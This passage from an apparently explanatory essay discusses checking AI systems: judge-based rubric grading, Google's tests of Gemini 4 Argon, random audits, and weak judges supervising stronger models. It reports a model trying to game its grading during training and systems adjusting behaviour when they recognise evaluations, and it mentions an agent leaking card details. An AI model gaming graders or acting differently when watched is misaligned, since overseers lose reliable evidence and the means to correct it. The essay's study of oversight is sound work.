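The experiments with rubrics support the first half of that position. With a stronger judge, the share of new credits that were wrong didn't grow, and a second judge showed when to stop training. Google's tests of Gemini 4 Argon, a leading model, are also mildly reassuring. The model didn't sabotage safety monitoring in situations Google built to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

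The main objection to such tests is that a model may recognise them. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes Christiano as saying that AI systems "can become aware that they are being tested". Gibbs also reports that these systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator wants. That would make good behaviour in Google's tempting situations less informative.

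It is less of a problem for a check like Yang and colleagues', in which two judges grade the same answers, because the model can't write one answer for the lenient judge and another for the strict one. An audit that picks ordinary jobs at random after the agent has finished them has a similar advantage, because there is no special test for the agent to recognise. If the agent behaves well because any job might be audited, the audit has worked. But an audit comes too late if the agent has already done something irreversible, such as sending customers' card details to a stranger.

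Both kinds of check also require a judge that can recognise bad work. The models in the rubric experiments were small, and their judges were among the best available. Geoffrey Hinton worries about models that are more capable than their judges, which he compared to a five-year-old supervising a tough adult. Within the narrow range that researchers tested, more capable models weren't harder to check. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs with the weak judge, the share of new credits that were wrong started near 39% and rose by about 25 points whether the model had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters. None of those models came close to surpassing the panel of judges, so the result is weak evidence about the situation Hinton describes.

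A judge doesn't always need to be as capable as the model, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. The shop owner can't write payment software but can test it by buying something and checking the card statement. With a good enough test of the result, a weak judge can supervise a strong agent on that task. Medical advice and long research reports have no such quick test, so leniency is likely to be hardest to remove there.
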